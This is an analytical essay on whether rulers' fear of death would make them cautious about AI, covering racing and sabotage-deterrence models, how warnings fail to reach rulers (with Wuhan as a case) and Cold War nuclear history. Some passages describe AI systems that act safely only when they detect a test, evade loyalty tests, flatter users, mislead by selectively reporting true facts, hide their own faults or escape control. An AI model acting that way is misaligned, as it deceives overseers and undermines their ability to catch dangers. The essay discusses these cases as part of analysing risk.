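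Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information also makes the race more dangerous. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. At that level, the second team would have to take so much risk to overtake it that winning would be no better than losing. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk for two teams is 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know no one's capability. A ruler's spies could therefore make him less safe by reporting that the race is close. If they reported a very large lead, he could take every precaution without losing the race.

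The model assigns a disaster a value of zero however many people die, which fits a selfish ruler well. Its assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough is less realistic. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, however slowly it is developed, the danger is greater than the model implies.

### When safer technology leads to more racing

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, it can deploy it without danger. Both states would rather lose the contest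 than suffer the disaster.

As in Binder's example from the previous section, making the technology safer can raise the total risk. In an example from a draft of the paper, where enmity between the two states is fairly low, both always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind could hold back, and above 20% the leader could too. Engineers who reduced the danger from just above 17% to just below it would therefore make a disaster more likely. Further improvements would make it less likely, because both states would already be deploying their most powerful versions.

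When states are more hostile to each other, they already deploy very dangerous versions of the technology, so safety improvements are more likely to help. A frightened ruler still faces a difficult choice about whether to share safety research. Sharing will probably make both rulers safer if his rival is going to deploy the technology anyway, but if only fear is holding the rival back, a small improvement could be enough to persuade him to deploy it.

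A rival state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a very hostile state will cut corners if it is behind but still capable enough to have a chance of winning. If it caught up, it could compete with less risk. The leading state may then deploy early to end the race before its rival causes a disaster, so a ruler who is ahead and wants to live has a reason to hurry. If the rival is too far behind to win even by cutting corners, it tends to hold back, and the leading state can be more patient.

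### When fear of death changes the game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but when both race, they end up worse off than if both had stopped. In an assurance game, each side prefers to stop if it trusts the other to stop. Rulers may face either game, depending partly on how likely they think AI is to kill them.

Katja Grace gives a simple example in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Two rulers each have 10 units to lose, and building AI uses up 1 unit. If either builds it, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which both lose everything. If there is no catastrophe and only one ruler has built AI, he takes the other's 10 units, but if both have built it, neither takes anything. The table shows what one ruler can expect at two levels of risk.

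| | Rival builds | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruler builds** | −2 at 10% risk, −6 at 50% risk | +7 at 10% risk, −1 at 50% risk |
| **Ruler stops** | −10 at either risk | 0 at either risk |

At a 10% risk, the ruler should build AI whatever his rival does. If his rival builds, building gets him −2 instead of −10, and if his rival stops, it gets him +7 instead of 0. The rival reasons in the same way, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets −2 when both could have had 0. At a 50% risk, he should build if his rival builds and stop if his rival stops. With these numbers, their shared fear of death turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game at a risk of 45%. Above 90%, he should stop even if his rival builds.

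In an assurance game, each ruler still needs some confidence that his rival will stop, but he needs less of it the higher he believes the risk to be. At a 50% risk, he should stop only if he is more than 80% confident that his rival will stop. At an 80% risk, he needs to be only 12.5% confident. Diplomacy, such as the US–China talks covered in a later section, could provide some of that confidence.

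A risk of 45% is far above most of the estimates given earlier. It is so high because Grace's rulers can gain or lose as much in the contest as they would lose in a catastrophe. If only 2 of a ruler's 10 units depended on the contest, because a victorious rival would leave him in office and he has little desire to dominate anyone, the game would become an assurance game at a risk of just over 8%. At a 15% risk, he should stop if he thinks his rival is at least about 47% likely to stop too. A ruler who expects the winner to destroy him would still be in a prisoner's dilemma at a 15% risk.

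*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model of two states. Each state either pauses or accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe by racing. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, they prefer a mutual pause, but each needs to trust the other to pause. If they think it would be even worse than that, each pauses whatever the other does. The model can also produce an outcome in which the state that is ahead fears catastrophe and pauses because it expects to win anyway, while a less fearful rival races to overtake it.

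Roussel and his co-authors allow for a catastrophe whose harm far exceeds the benefit of winning, which makes sense for a state that could lose its whole population. But for a selfish ruler who expects to die if he loses the contest, a catastrophe is hardly worse than defeat, so he may keep racing when his country would be better off pausing. The preprint cites expert statements and opinion polls to argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, but these are weak evidence of what a ruler privately believes. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

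### Is racing towards death in anyone's interest?

Grace argues that people have been too quick to call AI an arms race. In a 2023 essay for Time, she wrote that advanced AI itself may win the race, in which case rushing could be the losing move. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this is no reason for a city to join them, and governments' racing likewise doesn't show that racing is good for them.

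Grace describes a case in which a player should put everything into safety while the rival puts everything into speed. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom. The careful player gives up an even chance of winning, but half the benefit of his safety work also reaches his rival. Grace measures success by how well the future goes, and in her example a win for the rival would be almost as good as a win for the player.

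Suppose instead that a ruler wants to win for himself, and that his safety work would halve the risk of catastrophe from 7% to 3.5% but guarantee that he loses. He should choose safety only if losing would be worth more than 93% as much to him as winning. An elected leader close to retirement might meet that condition, but a dictator who expected his rival to overthrow him would not.

The main reply to Grace is that rulers rate the risk differently. Suppose one ruler thinks the risk is 50% and the other thinks it is 10%. The second will build AI whatever the first does. If the first knows this, he should build it too, because his payoff is −6 if he builds and −10 if he doesn't. The race goes ahead even though he believes they are both making a terrible mistake. A race can also happen when both privately believe the risk is 50%, because each will build if he is only 70% confident that the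 other will stop.

Grace answers that people can change each other's minds. If AI is likely to kill everyone, a foreign ruler has as much reason to avoid it as a domestic one, and someone can explain this to him. She points out that countries with very different cultures have avoided cloning humans without any explicit agreement. But a ruler gives up very little power by refusing to clone people, so cloning is a much easier case than AI.

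Even rulers who agree about the risk may race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors may do so however large the shared catastrophe, if the winner gains a large enough advantage. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a similar result from a model of companies by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (not the Bruce Bueno de Mesquita of selectorate theory), Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. The companies may continue even when they expect building the AI to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

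This logic is strongest when nothing a ruler does will affect his rival. In the same model, a company that can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach leads its competitors to slow down too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Suppose a rival is 50% likely to stop if the ruler builds AI. At a 50% risk, building is then worth −3.5 to the ruler. He does better by stopping if his restraint would raise the chance that the rival stops to more than 65%. That threshold is lower than the 80% he would need if his example had no influence, but he has to stop visibly enough for the rival to believe him.

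### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Rulers who disagree about whether AI can be controlled may still agree that they don't want a rival to build it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises the reasoning. A state that builds a superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it controls the system, and could endanger everyone if it doesn't. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they will probably threaten to sabotage the project.

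A ruler has a personal reason to stop a rival's AI whether he thinks AI is uncontrollable and fears the system will kill him, or thinks it is easy to control and fears it will obey his rival. Deterrence makes him hold back his own AI because he fears what the rival will do to his data centres, but it doesn't make him more afraid of the AI itself.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the clearest reason to act would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. They argue that states could carry out such sabotage because advanced AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and most AI companies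 have weak security.

The threat works only if the rival believes that the ruler would rather attack than wait. Suppose the ruler thinks there is a 5% chance that his rival will lose control of the AI and that he will die as a result. If the rival keeps control, the ruler expects to lose 20% of the value of his prospects. If he waits, he therefore expects to lose 24% of that value overall (5% + 0.95 × 20%). If an attack would certainly end the project, he should order it unless it has more than a 24% chance of starting a war that kills him. If he feared only loss of control, he should accept at most a 5% chance of such a war. The threat is therefore believable mainly because he fears an AI that obeys his rival.

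Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a ruler who gives up his programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so he might as well continue and hope to succeed. In Grace's example with a 10% risk, a ruler whose rival has stopped gains 7 units by building AI. If he would lose only the 1 unit he spent when sabotaged, he should try whenever he has more than a one-in-eight chance of escaping sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that he would also have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would slow it down, and that other states could take harsher measures if he persisted. Those measures would deter him more but bring both rulers closer to war.

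Other objections concern what rulers would know. Rehman and colleagues warn that bad intelligence could lead to a premature attack, and Jason Ross Arnold notes that AI progress is hard to observe and may come in sudden jumps. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these problems make conflict more likely, but argue that they would exist in any race to superintelligence. They want states to discuss in advance what would provoke them, and to let each other verify what they are building. David Abecassis worries that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that by most projections it would take months or years.

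Abecassis, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that governments will have the foresight to threaten sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. A ruler would therefore probably have the means to attack, but he would still have to believe his agencies' warning and accept the personal risk of acting on it.

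*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable such a system would be. A ruler could protect his data centres so well against hackers that only a missile could stop their work, and his rival would then have to choose between starting a war and doing nothing. The ruler could also move the work to secret sites and let fewer people know about it. This might protect the project from his rival, but fewer people would be able to notice that the AI was getting out of control.

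## Whether the ruler would learn of the danger and let others act on it

Secrecy is not the only thing that can keep a warning about AI from a ruler. How cautious his fear of death makes him depends on how large he believes the danger is. If the true risk of catastrophe is 5% a year and his officials tell him it is 0.1%, he will take precautions suited to a 0.1% risk.

A ruler can study past coups, but an AI catastrophe has no precedent, and one that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. He could learn something from smaller accidents, but if engineers regain control each time, he may conclude that they always will. He can't inspect an AI system himself, so he depends on what other people tell him, and many of them have reasons to say that all is well.

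### From the engineer to the ruler

Suppose an engineer notices that a new AI system follows its safety rules only when it detects a test. Her warning can reach the ruler through the head of her laboratory, then the minister, then the ruler's adviser, but each of these people, including the engineer, gains something by keeping quiet.

By staying silent, the engineer keeps her job and avoids looking foolish if she has misread the tests. The head of the laboratory keeps his funding, his launch date and his lead over a competitor. The minister approved the project and promised results, so a warning would count against him. It might also look like an attempt to shift the blame upward. *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases* describes this fear among Chinese local officials who have to report outbreaks. The adviser could lose the ruler's trust by passing on a warning, and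 may have recommended the project himself. Even a head of government may have to take back a warning, as the Soviet premier Georgy Malenkov did in 1954 after saying that nuclear war would destroy civilisation.

All four would die in a catastrophe too. But each can tell himself that his silence makes little difference to whether it happens, while speaking up would damage his career immediately.

If each of the four passes on bad news 70% of the time, the ruler hears 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, of the warnings, even though none of them is especially dishonest. A ruler who wants the truth does better to shorten the chain than to look for one honest minister. Removing two of the four would raise the figure to 49%, while replacing one with someone who always passes on bad news would raise it only to 34%.

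Officials can also soften a warning without suppressing it. If the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster, and each of the four people who pass the warning up, starting with the engineer, lowers the figure by 30%, the ruler hears 2.4%.

Repeated warnings help if people make a new decision each time about whether to pass them on. With five such warnings, the chance that at least one gets through is 75%. But a minister who has decided to protect the project will probably withhold all five.

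Some filtering is useful, because a ruler who heard every engineer's worries would soon stop listening. Suppose only 5 of 100 warnings are serious. Good filtering would remove most of the other 95. Frightened officials would let through about 24 of the 100, including only about one of the serious ones. Serious warnings may be even less likely to get through than others, because they are the least welcome.

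### Why fear hides bad news

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Wintrobe (1998) named the ruler's side of this problem, which is that a dictator can command praise but can't find out whether people mean it. His example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. After Greek cities sent him every prize they had, Nero decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so a dictator who becomes more powerful may know less about what threatens him.

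In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that his own officials had assembled, and was visibly shocked when people jeered. He was dead within four days. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses his case to introduce a model of when people's fear of a ruler makes him less safe. If a regime is mildly repressive, praise is usually sincere and the ruler can rely on it. If it is extremely repressive, nobody believes the praise, but the ruler has so many police that he can easily send them out whether or not there is a plot. He is most at risk between these extremes, where he may gamble that the praise is sincere.

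The same reasoning applies to reports about AI. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is dangerous. A reassuring report should lower his estimate to about 2% if officials would hide the danger only 10% of the time, but only to 16% if they would hide it 76% of the time, as in the chain above. A ruler who knew they would hide it that often would hardly be reassured, and might delay the launch as a precaution.

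A ruler is in a worse position with AI than with rebels for two reasons. A large police force makes it easier to guard against revolt, but it doesn't reduce what he would lose by delaying a valuable AI system. And false praise can protect him from opponents, who may not challenge a ruler they believe is popular, while false reports that an AI system is safe do nothing to reduce the danger.

### Loyal advisers and able ones

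A ruler could try to solve the problem by appointing a brilliant adviser who understands AI, but he might not dare to. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) why an able adviser can be more dangerous to a ruler. Suppose that the ruler is weak 20% of the time, that a plot against him would succeed only then, and that a plotter who fails is killed. An able adviser can recognise when the ruler is weak and strike then, while a mediocre one stays loyal because he can't tell, and a plot would have an 80% chance of getting him killed. A ruler who fears betrayal therefore has a reason to choose the mediocre adviser, who is also less likely to know which of the engineers' warnings are serious.

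Egorov and Sonin expect weak and vulnerable dictators to make this choice most often. A secure ruler can appoint abler advisers at less risk and, as an earlier section showed, has more reason to spend spare money on AI safety. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a co-author of the paper calls its model a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. It can't be used to estimate how many good advisers a particular ruler has turned away. It also leaves out the easy compromise of consulting a brilliant scientist about AI while keeping him well away from the army.

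### What happened in Wuhan

The first weeks of Covid-19 in China are a well-documented case of warnings not being passed up the chain of command, even though the country's ruler had asked for them. After the SARS epidemic of 2003 killed more than 700 people, China built an electronic system for hospitals to report infections to a national database. Official standards required hospitals to report unknown infectious diseases within two hours. In January 2018, Xi Jinping told officials to stay vigilant against diseases like SARS. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026) reports that the health authorities rehearsed their response to an imported coronavirus in July 2019.

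In late December 2019, a private laboratory found that a virus from a Wuhan patient closely resembled SARS, and told the hospital and the city's disease control centre. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021) reports that on 30 December the city's health commission ordered hospitals to email it their cases of unexplained pneumonia by 4 p.m., and that in early January hospitals could enter confirmed cases in the national system only after city and provincial officials approved. George Gao, the head of China's national disease control centre, first heard of the outbreak from social media on 30 December.

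Police then reprimanded doctors who had shared warnings, and state television called them rumourmongers. From 5 to 17 January, Wuhan reported no new confirmed cases, although hospitals were filling up. The city's annual political meetings ran from 6 to 10 January and the province's from 11 to 17 January. Lv and her co-authors attribute the silence to how China promotes local leaders. These leaders' careers depended mainly on social stability and economic growth. Hospitals had to obey them, while the national disease control centre could only give advice.

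On 13 January, Thailand reported a case in a traveller from Wuhan. *China Confronts COVID-19* (Kang, 2021), an Associated Press investigation based partly on leaked documents, reports that this case finally convinced leaders in Beijing of the danger. The next day, the national health minister, Ma Xiaowei, privately told provincial officials to prepare for a pandemic. The public heard nothing of this until 20 January, when Xi first commented publicly on the virus. During those six days, more than 3,000 people caught it, and one Wuhan neighbourhood held a banquet for tens of thousands.

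Local officials' silence explains only part of Beijing's delay. Kang could not establish whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them. A Hong Kong microbiologist said he had told disease control offices at every level, including Beijing, about six infections in Shenzhen, but the infections did not appear in the national count. Frontline's *A Timeline of China's Response in the First Days of COVID-19* (2021) reports that the National Health Commission had secretly forbidden laboratories to publish their findings without permission. The Chinese government denies suppressing information and says Xi had issued instructions on the outbreak by 7 January, but it has not published them in detail.

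Some experts also misread the evidence. Yang points out that by early January they had clinical data and several genetic sequences, but gave too much weight to a link with one seafood market and too little to the possibility that people were infecting each other. An expert could likewise sincerely assure a ruler who had been warned about AI that the danger was not serious.

Wuhan is an imperfect guide to AI. The virus kept filling hospitals and crossed a border, so local officials could not have hidden it for more than a few weeks. A hidden fault in an AI system might show no sign until it was too late to act. But few organisations can build the most advanced AI, so a ruler could place people he trusts in all of them, which he could never do with thousands of hospitals. Wuhan is also famous because the warnings failed, so we can't use it to judge how often warnings succeed.

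Beijing has since tried to repair the system. Laws that came into force in late 2025 protect people who report outbreaks, and a measure announced in February 2026 rewards the first person to report signs of a major one. But the health commission published its draft of the main reform in October 2020, and the legislature didn't pass it until April 2025. Yang thinks one reason for the delay is that the government had staked its reputation on its success against Covid-19, which made it awkward to examine the early mistakes. A ruler who had presented AI as a national triumph would find it just as awkward to admit that his best system was unsafe.

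### An AI adviser that flatters the ruler

A ruler might try to avoid relying on frightened officials by having an AI system read the engineers' test results and report to him directly. The system would replace four people who fear him, and it might not share their fear. This would be a real improvement if its reports were honest.

Current AI systems tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, a flattering model left users more convinced that they were right in a personal quarrel and less willing to resolve it. Users also rated the flattering answers more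 highly and trusted them more.

These were ordinary people asking about their own lives, so the results may not carry over to a head of state asking about weapons or laboratories. But a ruler can choose which system advises him, and if he is like the people in the experiments, he will prefer the one that flatters him. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update had made the model too flattering, and many of its millions of users complained. A system built for one ruler would have very few users, and most of them would be afraid to complain.

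Knowing about flattery may not protect a ruler from it. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a flattering chatbot could make even a perfectly rational user confident of something false. This could happen even when the chatbot made only true statements, and even when the user knew it might be flattering him. An adviser can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to mention. If an AI system failed 10 of its 200 safety tests, a ruler who heard only about the 190 it passed would hear nothing false. Because these results come from a simulation, they show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

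The ruler's position is worse if the adviser is itself the danger. Suppose he tests it on 100 ordinary problems he already knows about, such as corrupt contracts and late deliveries, and it reports 95 of them. He would have good reason to trust it on such problems, but he would have learned very little about whether it would report a fault in itself.

### Safety measures that threaten the ruler

A ruler who hears a warning and believes it still has to let other people act on it. He can choose among ways of preventing a catastrophe, and they affect his power very differently, so we can't assume, as the self-preservation argument does, that whatever protects him protects everyone.

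| Measure | How it could lower the risk | What it could do to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | They find faults that the developer missed or hid | They can contradict him with evidence |
| Protected whistleblowers | Engineers can go around frightened superiors | People can safely expose his other secrets |
| Published incident reports | Other developers learn from accidents | Rivals and citizens learn of his mistakes |
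| Central shutdown authority | He can stop a faulty system | He can also switch off his opponents' systems |
| Tests of an AI's loyalty to him | They may reveal hidden aims | They make AI safer to use in his army and police |

The ruler from the earlier section values staying in power at $10 billion and faces an 8% yearly chance of removal and a 1% yearly chance of AI catastrophe. Suppose auditors, whistleblowers and published reports would together halve the risk of catastrophe to 0.5% but raise his chance of removal to 9%. If removal means death, the lower risk of catastrophe is worth about $46 million to him and the higher risk of removal costs him about $99 million, so he refuses. A shutdown switch and loyalty tests might lower the risk of catastrophe only to 0.8%, but they wouldn't weaken his hold on power. They are worth about $18 million to him, so he chooses them, which leaves everyone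 else with a 0.8% risk instead of 0.5%.

But if he can retire safely to a life worth $8 billion, he accepts the auditors and whistleblowers, because they are then worth about $49 million to him and cost him only about $20 million. This is another reason to expect more openness about AI from an elected leader with a comfortable retirement ahead of her, although she too would dislike a whistleblower speaking up a month before the election.

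Rulers already give up some competence in government to avoid being challenged. In a survey of research on dictatorships, Egorov and Sonin describe rulers who restrict the press even though a free press could tell them which officials are failing and so make the bureaucracy more efficient.

The measures he prefers also protect him imperfectly against AI. A shutdown switch helps only if he is warned in time to use it, and he depends on the same chain of officials for that warning. A loyalty test may miss a disloyal system that can recognise when it is being tested. A completely loyal system would pass the test but could still cause a disaster by carrying out a reckless order.

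A ruler might compromise by setting up a secret hotline for engineers to warn his office, or by appointing auditors who report only to him. These would give him much of the information without giving it to his opponents. China's new protections for people who report outbreaks partly follow this approach, because they encourage citizens to bring warnings to the state. But secret auditors can lose their jobs, or worse, for bringing bad news, so they may withhold it too. Secret reports also can't show a foreign rival that the ruler is being careful, which might have persuaded the rival to hold back his own AI.

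### Acting once he believes it

The strongest point in the autocrat's favour is speed. Three days after Xi's first public comments on the virus, the government locked down Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people. Yanzhong Huang, who criticises China's early handling of the outbreak, writes that the government's draconian measures appear to have significantly reduced new cases in a relatively short time. An autocrat who became convinced that an AI system was about to escape control could order soldiers into the data centres immediately, without waiting for a legislature or a court. Chinese official texts already mention loss of control, so an official who raised the danger there would not be introducing a new idea.

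Elected leaders can also ignore a danger that threatens them personally. Kang notes that Donald Trump dismissed COVID-19 despite warnings from his own staff, and that Jair Bolsonaro called it "a little cold". Britain's Boris Johnson was slow to impose restrictions, and in April 2020 he was in intensive care with the disease. All three could read about the outbreak in the newspapers by late January 2020, but they didn't believe it was serious enough to act on, and concern for their own safety couldn't motivate them until they did.

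Elected leaders face further problems with AI. The companies that build the most powerful systems know the most about what is wrong with them, but also make money by selling them, so their executives have the same reason to stay silent as the head of the laboratory in the example. Political parties can also turn a technical question into a test of loyalty, so that a leader who changes her mind appears to have joined the other side.

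A democratic leader has more ways to hear the truth than an autocrat. Suppose that warnings can reach her through three independent routes, such as her officials, the press and the legislature, and that each works 24% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is 56%. If she then needs approval from a legislature that agrees only 40% of the time, she acts on 22% of warnings, slightly fewer than an autocrat who hears 24% and acts on them all. She does better than the autocrat if the legislature agrees more than 43% of the time, or if she can order an emergency shutdown on her own authority. If the autocrat punishes the first person to bring him bad news, he acts on far fewer than 24% of warnings.

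## What rulers did when nuclear weapons threatened them personally

The threat of nuclear war is the closest earlier test of the self-preservation argument. By the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's capital within about half an hour. A ruler who started a war between them could expect to die in it, along with most of the people who kept him in power. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Rulers' fear for their own lives could explain that, but so could moral revulsion or luck. What rulers said in private and what they built help to show how much their fear mattered.

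### Malenkov names the danger

Georgy Malenkov became head of the Soviet government when Stalin died in March 1953. He depended on fewer than a dozen men in the Presidium, the Communist Party's top committee, and less directly on a Central Committee of a hundred or so. On 12 March 1954, he told a meeting of voters that a new world war fought with modern weapons "means the end of world civilization", as quoted in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hydrogen Bomb*. TIME's *The Cold War* reported that this was news to Russians, whose leaders had always told them that such a war would destroy only capitalism.

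Malenkov's colleagues soon had expert evidence that he was right. According to David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), leading Soviet physicists drafted an article that month warning that about 100 hydrogen bombs could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The minister in charge of the nuclear programme sent it to Malenkov, Nikita Khrushchev and Vyacheslav Molotov on 1 April. But on 26 April, Malenkov withdrew his statement and told the Soviet parliament that a new war would bring down the capitalist system.

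Despite the retraction, the Central Committee met on 31 January 1955 to remove Malenkov. *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (Wilson Center, 1955) contains part of the debate. Khrushchev, the party's first secretary, complained that foreign communists had taken Malenkov's words for the party line. Malenkov had protested that his colleagues had looked at the speech before he gave it. Molotov, the foreign minister, called the statement "a very dangerous theoretical error". He argued that Marx had predicted the triumph of communism, so a communist could not say that a war might destroy both sides. He was also annoyed that the Italian communist leader Palmiro Togliatti had repeated the idea that month.

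The Central Committee's decree, which Khrushchev read out on 8 February, gave a more practical reason. It accused Malenkov of encouraging people to do nothing while the imperialists practised "atomic blackmail" (Wilson Center's *[Uncorrected] Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955)). Khrushchev added that a war would end capitalism and expand the Soviet Union's borders. At the January meeting, he had said that the Americans were testing whether Soviet leaders were nervous, and that he had feared Malenkov would take fright and surrender if Malenkov met Winston Churchill alone. Malenkov's colleagues knew that rivals abroad may press a ruler harder if he admits he is afraid of a war.

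The nuclear statement probably didn't cause Malenkov's fall. The decree also blamed him for his alliance with Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief whom the leadership had executed in 1953, for favouring light industry, and for the state of Soviet farming. A CIA study found that by the end of 1954 a faction in the Presidium was already strong enough to insist on changes. The Cold War International History Project treats his demotion as one in a series in which Khrushchev's rivals lost their positions.

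Even so, the statement gave his rivals something to use against him. An official watching this would have learned that he could lose his job for describing a danger that threatened everyone in the room. Malenkov's supporters would have died in a nuclear war too, but they still punished him for saying so, because his words threatened the party's doctrine and its bargaining position. This counts against the first section's suggestion that supporters' fear of death could make precaution an easy way for a ruler to please them. In his resignation statement, printed in *Malenkov Resigns* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, 1955), he promised to do his next job conscientiously under the Central Committee's guidance. He kept his seat on the Presidium and became minister for power stations.

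### Khrushchev changes his mind

Khrushchev later told the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal that after he became first secretary, in September 1953, and learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he couldn't sleep for several days. He slept again once he had convinced himself that nobody could ever use them. If he remembered correctly, he was already afraid of nuclear war when he attacked Malenkov for warning about it.

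Khrushchev's public position moved slowly towards Malenkov's. In February 1956, he told a party congress that war with the capitalist countries was no longer inevitable. In July 1963, his Central Committee published a letter to the Chinese communists pointing out that an atomic bomb kills workers and capitalists alike. Malenkov had said roughly the same thing nine years earlier, but by 1963 Khrushchev had no strong rival who could use such a statement against him.

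Fear didn't stop Khrushchev from taking great risks. He put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, then withdrew them when the crisis frightened him. General Andrian Danilevich, who later helped to write the Soviet Union's secret war plans, was serving with its forces in Eastern Europe at the time, and his unit was sure that war would begin within 24 hours. He told interviewers for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, that a nuclear launch was "well within the realm of the possible" under Khrushchev. Khrushchev may have badly wanted to avoid a nuclear war and still have made one more likely.

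### Brezhnev and the button

Leonid Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev in 1964. In 1972, the General Staff ran the last of three exercises on an American first strike. Danilevich says that Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, heard the results of its computer models. The models predicted that the armed forces would shrink to a thousandth of their strength, 80 million citizens would die, and the country would lose 85% of its industry. Lethal radiation would cover the European part of the Soviet Union.

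The exercise included three real missile launches with dummy warheads, and the staff had given Brezhnev a button to press. Danilevich, who was standing close by, recalls that Brezhnev turned pale, that his hand shook, and that he asked the defence minister several times whether this was definitely only an exercise.

General Danilevich is the only witness to this scene in Hines and colleagues, and he was speaking 20 years later. But he had described the same behaviour in exercises generally in an earlier interview, and the officials around Brezhnev acted as if the results had been alarming. They never published Danilevich's summary of the results, because they thought it would damage morale. In later studies, analysts adjusted the models so that more warheads failed or missed and fewer exploded on the ground, where they create the most fallout. Danilevich says this made nuclear war look "more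 palatable".

Brezhnev's fear also seems to have made him avoid the subject. According to Danilevich, Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions so much that he left them to his defence minister and let the ministry decide what forces it needed. In the same year as the exercise, he signed an arms control agreement that froze the number of missile launchers on each side. But by 1975 or 1976 the build-up had resumed, and Danilevich says that nobody who planned it considered what would happen if the two sides used the weapons.

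Brezhnev feared nuclear war but kept building missiles, partly because doing so pleased powerful supporters. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes how the heads of the defence industry supplied more weapons than the armed forces had asked for. When some officials suggested cutting the number of missiles, the industry's leaders objected that people would lose their jobs. In selectorate theory, missile contracts were private goods for members of the winning coalition, and Brezhnev's fear of nuclear war gave him no reason to stop awarding them as long as he thought he could avoid one.

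In November 1960, Dwight Eisenhower's science adviser briefed him on the first American plan to coordinate all the country's nuclear strikes. The plan had 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union, and its fallout would have exceeded the limits set by the American military's own chiefs. Eisenhower told an aide that the plan frightened the devil out of him, as David Rosenberg recounts in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), but he approved it within weeks.

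Frightened leaders did invest in some safety measures, though. Burr and Savranskaya report that as Soviet political leaders came to understand nuclear war better in the late 1960s, they insisted on stronger missile silos and better warning systems, so that they could retaliate after an attack and wouldn't have to strike first on a suspicion. Kosygin opposed striking first and even launching on a warning, and he forbade officials to discuss it.

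### Mao and Castro

Other rulers seemed willing to accept a nuclear war. In November 1957, Mao Zedong told communist leaders in Moscow that if the worst happened, half of the world's about 2.7 billion people would die, but the other half would survive in a socialist world. China had no nuclear weapons yet, and Mao wanted the Soviet Union to stand up to the United States. He lost nothing by sounding fearless, and it might have made his allies bolder and his enemies more careful.

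Mao's behaviour in 1969 is better evidence of what he felt. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on the border that March, and Soviet officials had hinted at a strike on China's nuclear sites. The historian Yang Kuisong describes in *The Sino-Soviet Border Clash of 1969* (2000) how Chinese leaders came to fear that Moscow would attack just as its negotiators arrived for talks in October. Mao went to Wuhan and other leaders scattered across the country. The government had told ordinary people to dig tunnels, but most Beijing residents stayed in the city. Leaving Beijing protected only the leaders, but Mao also agreed to the talks, which made everyone safer.

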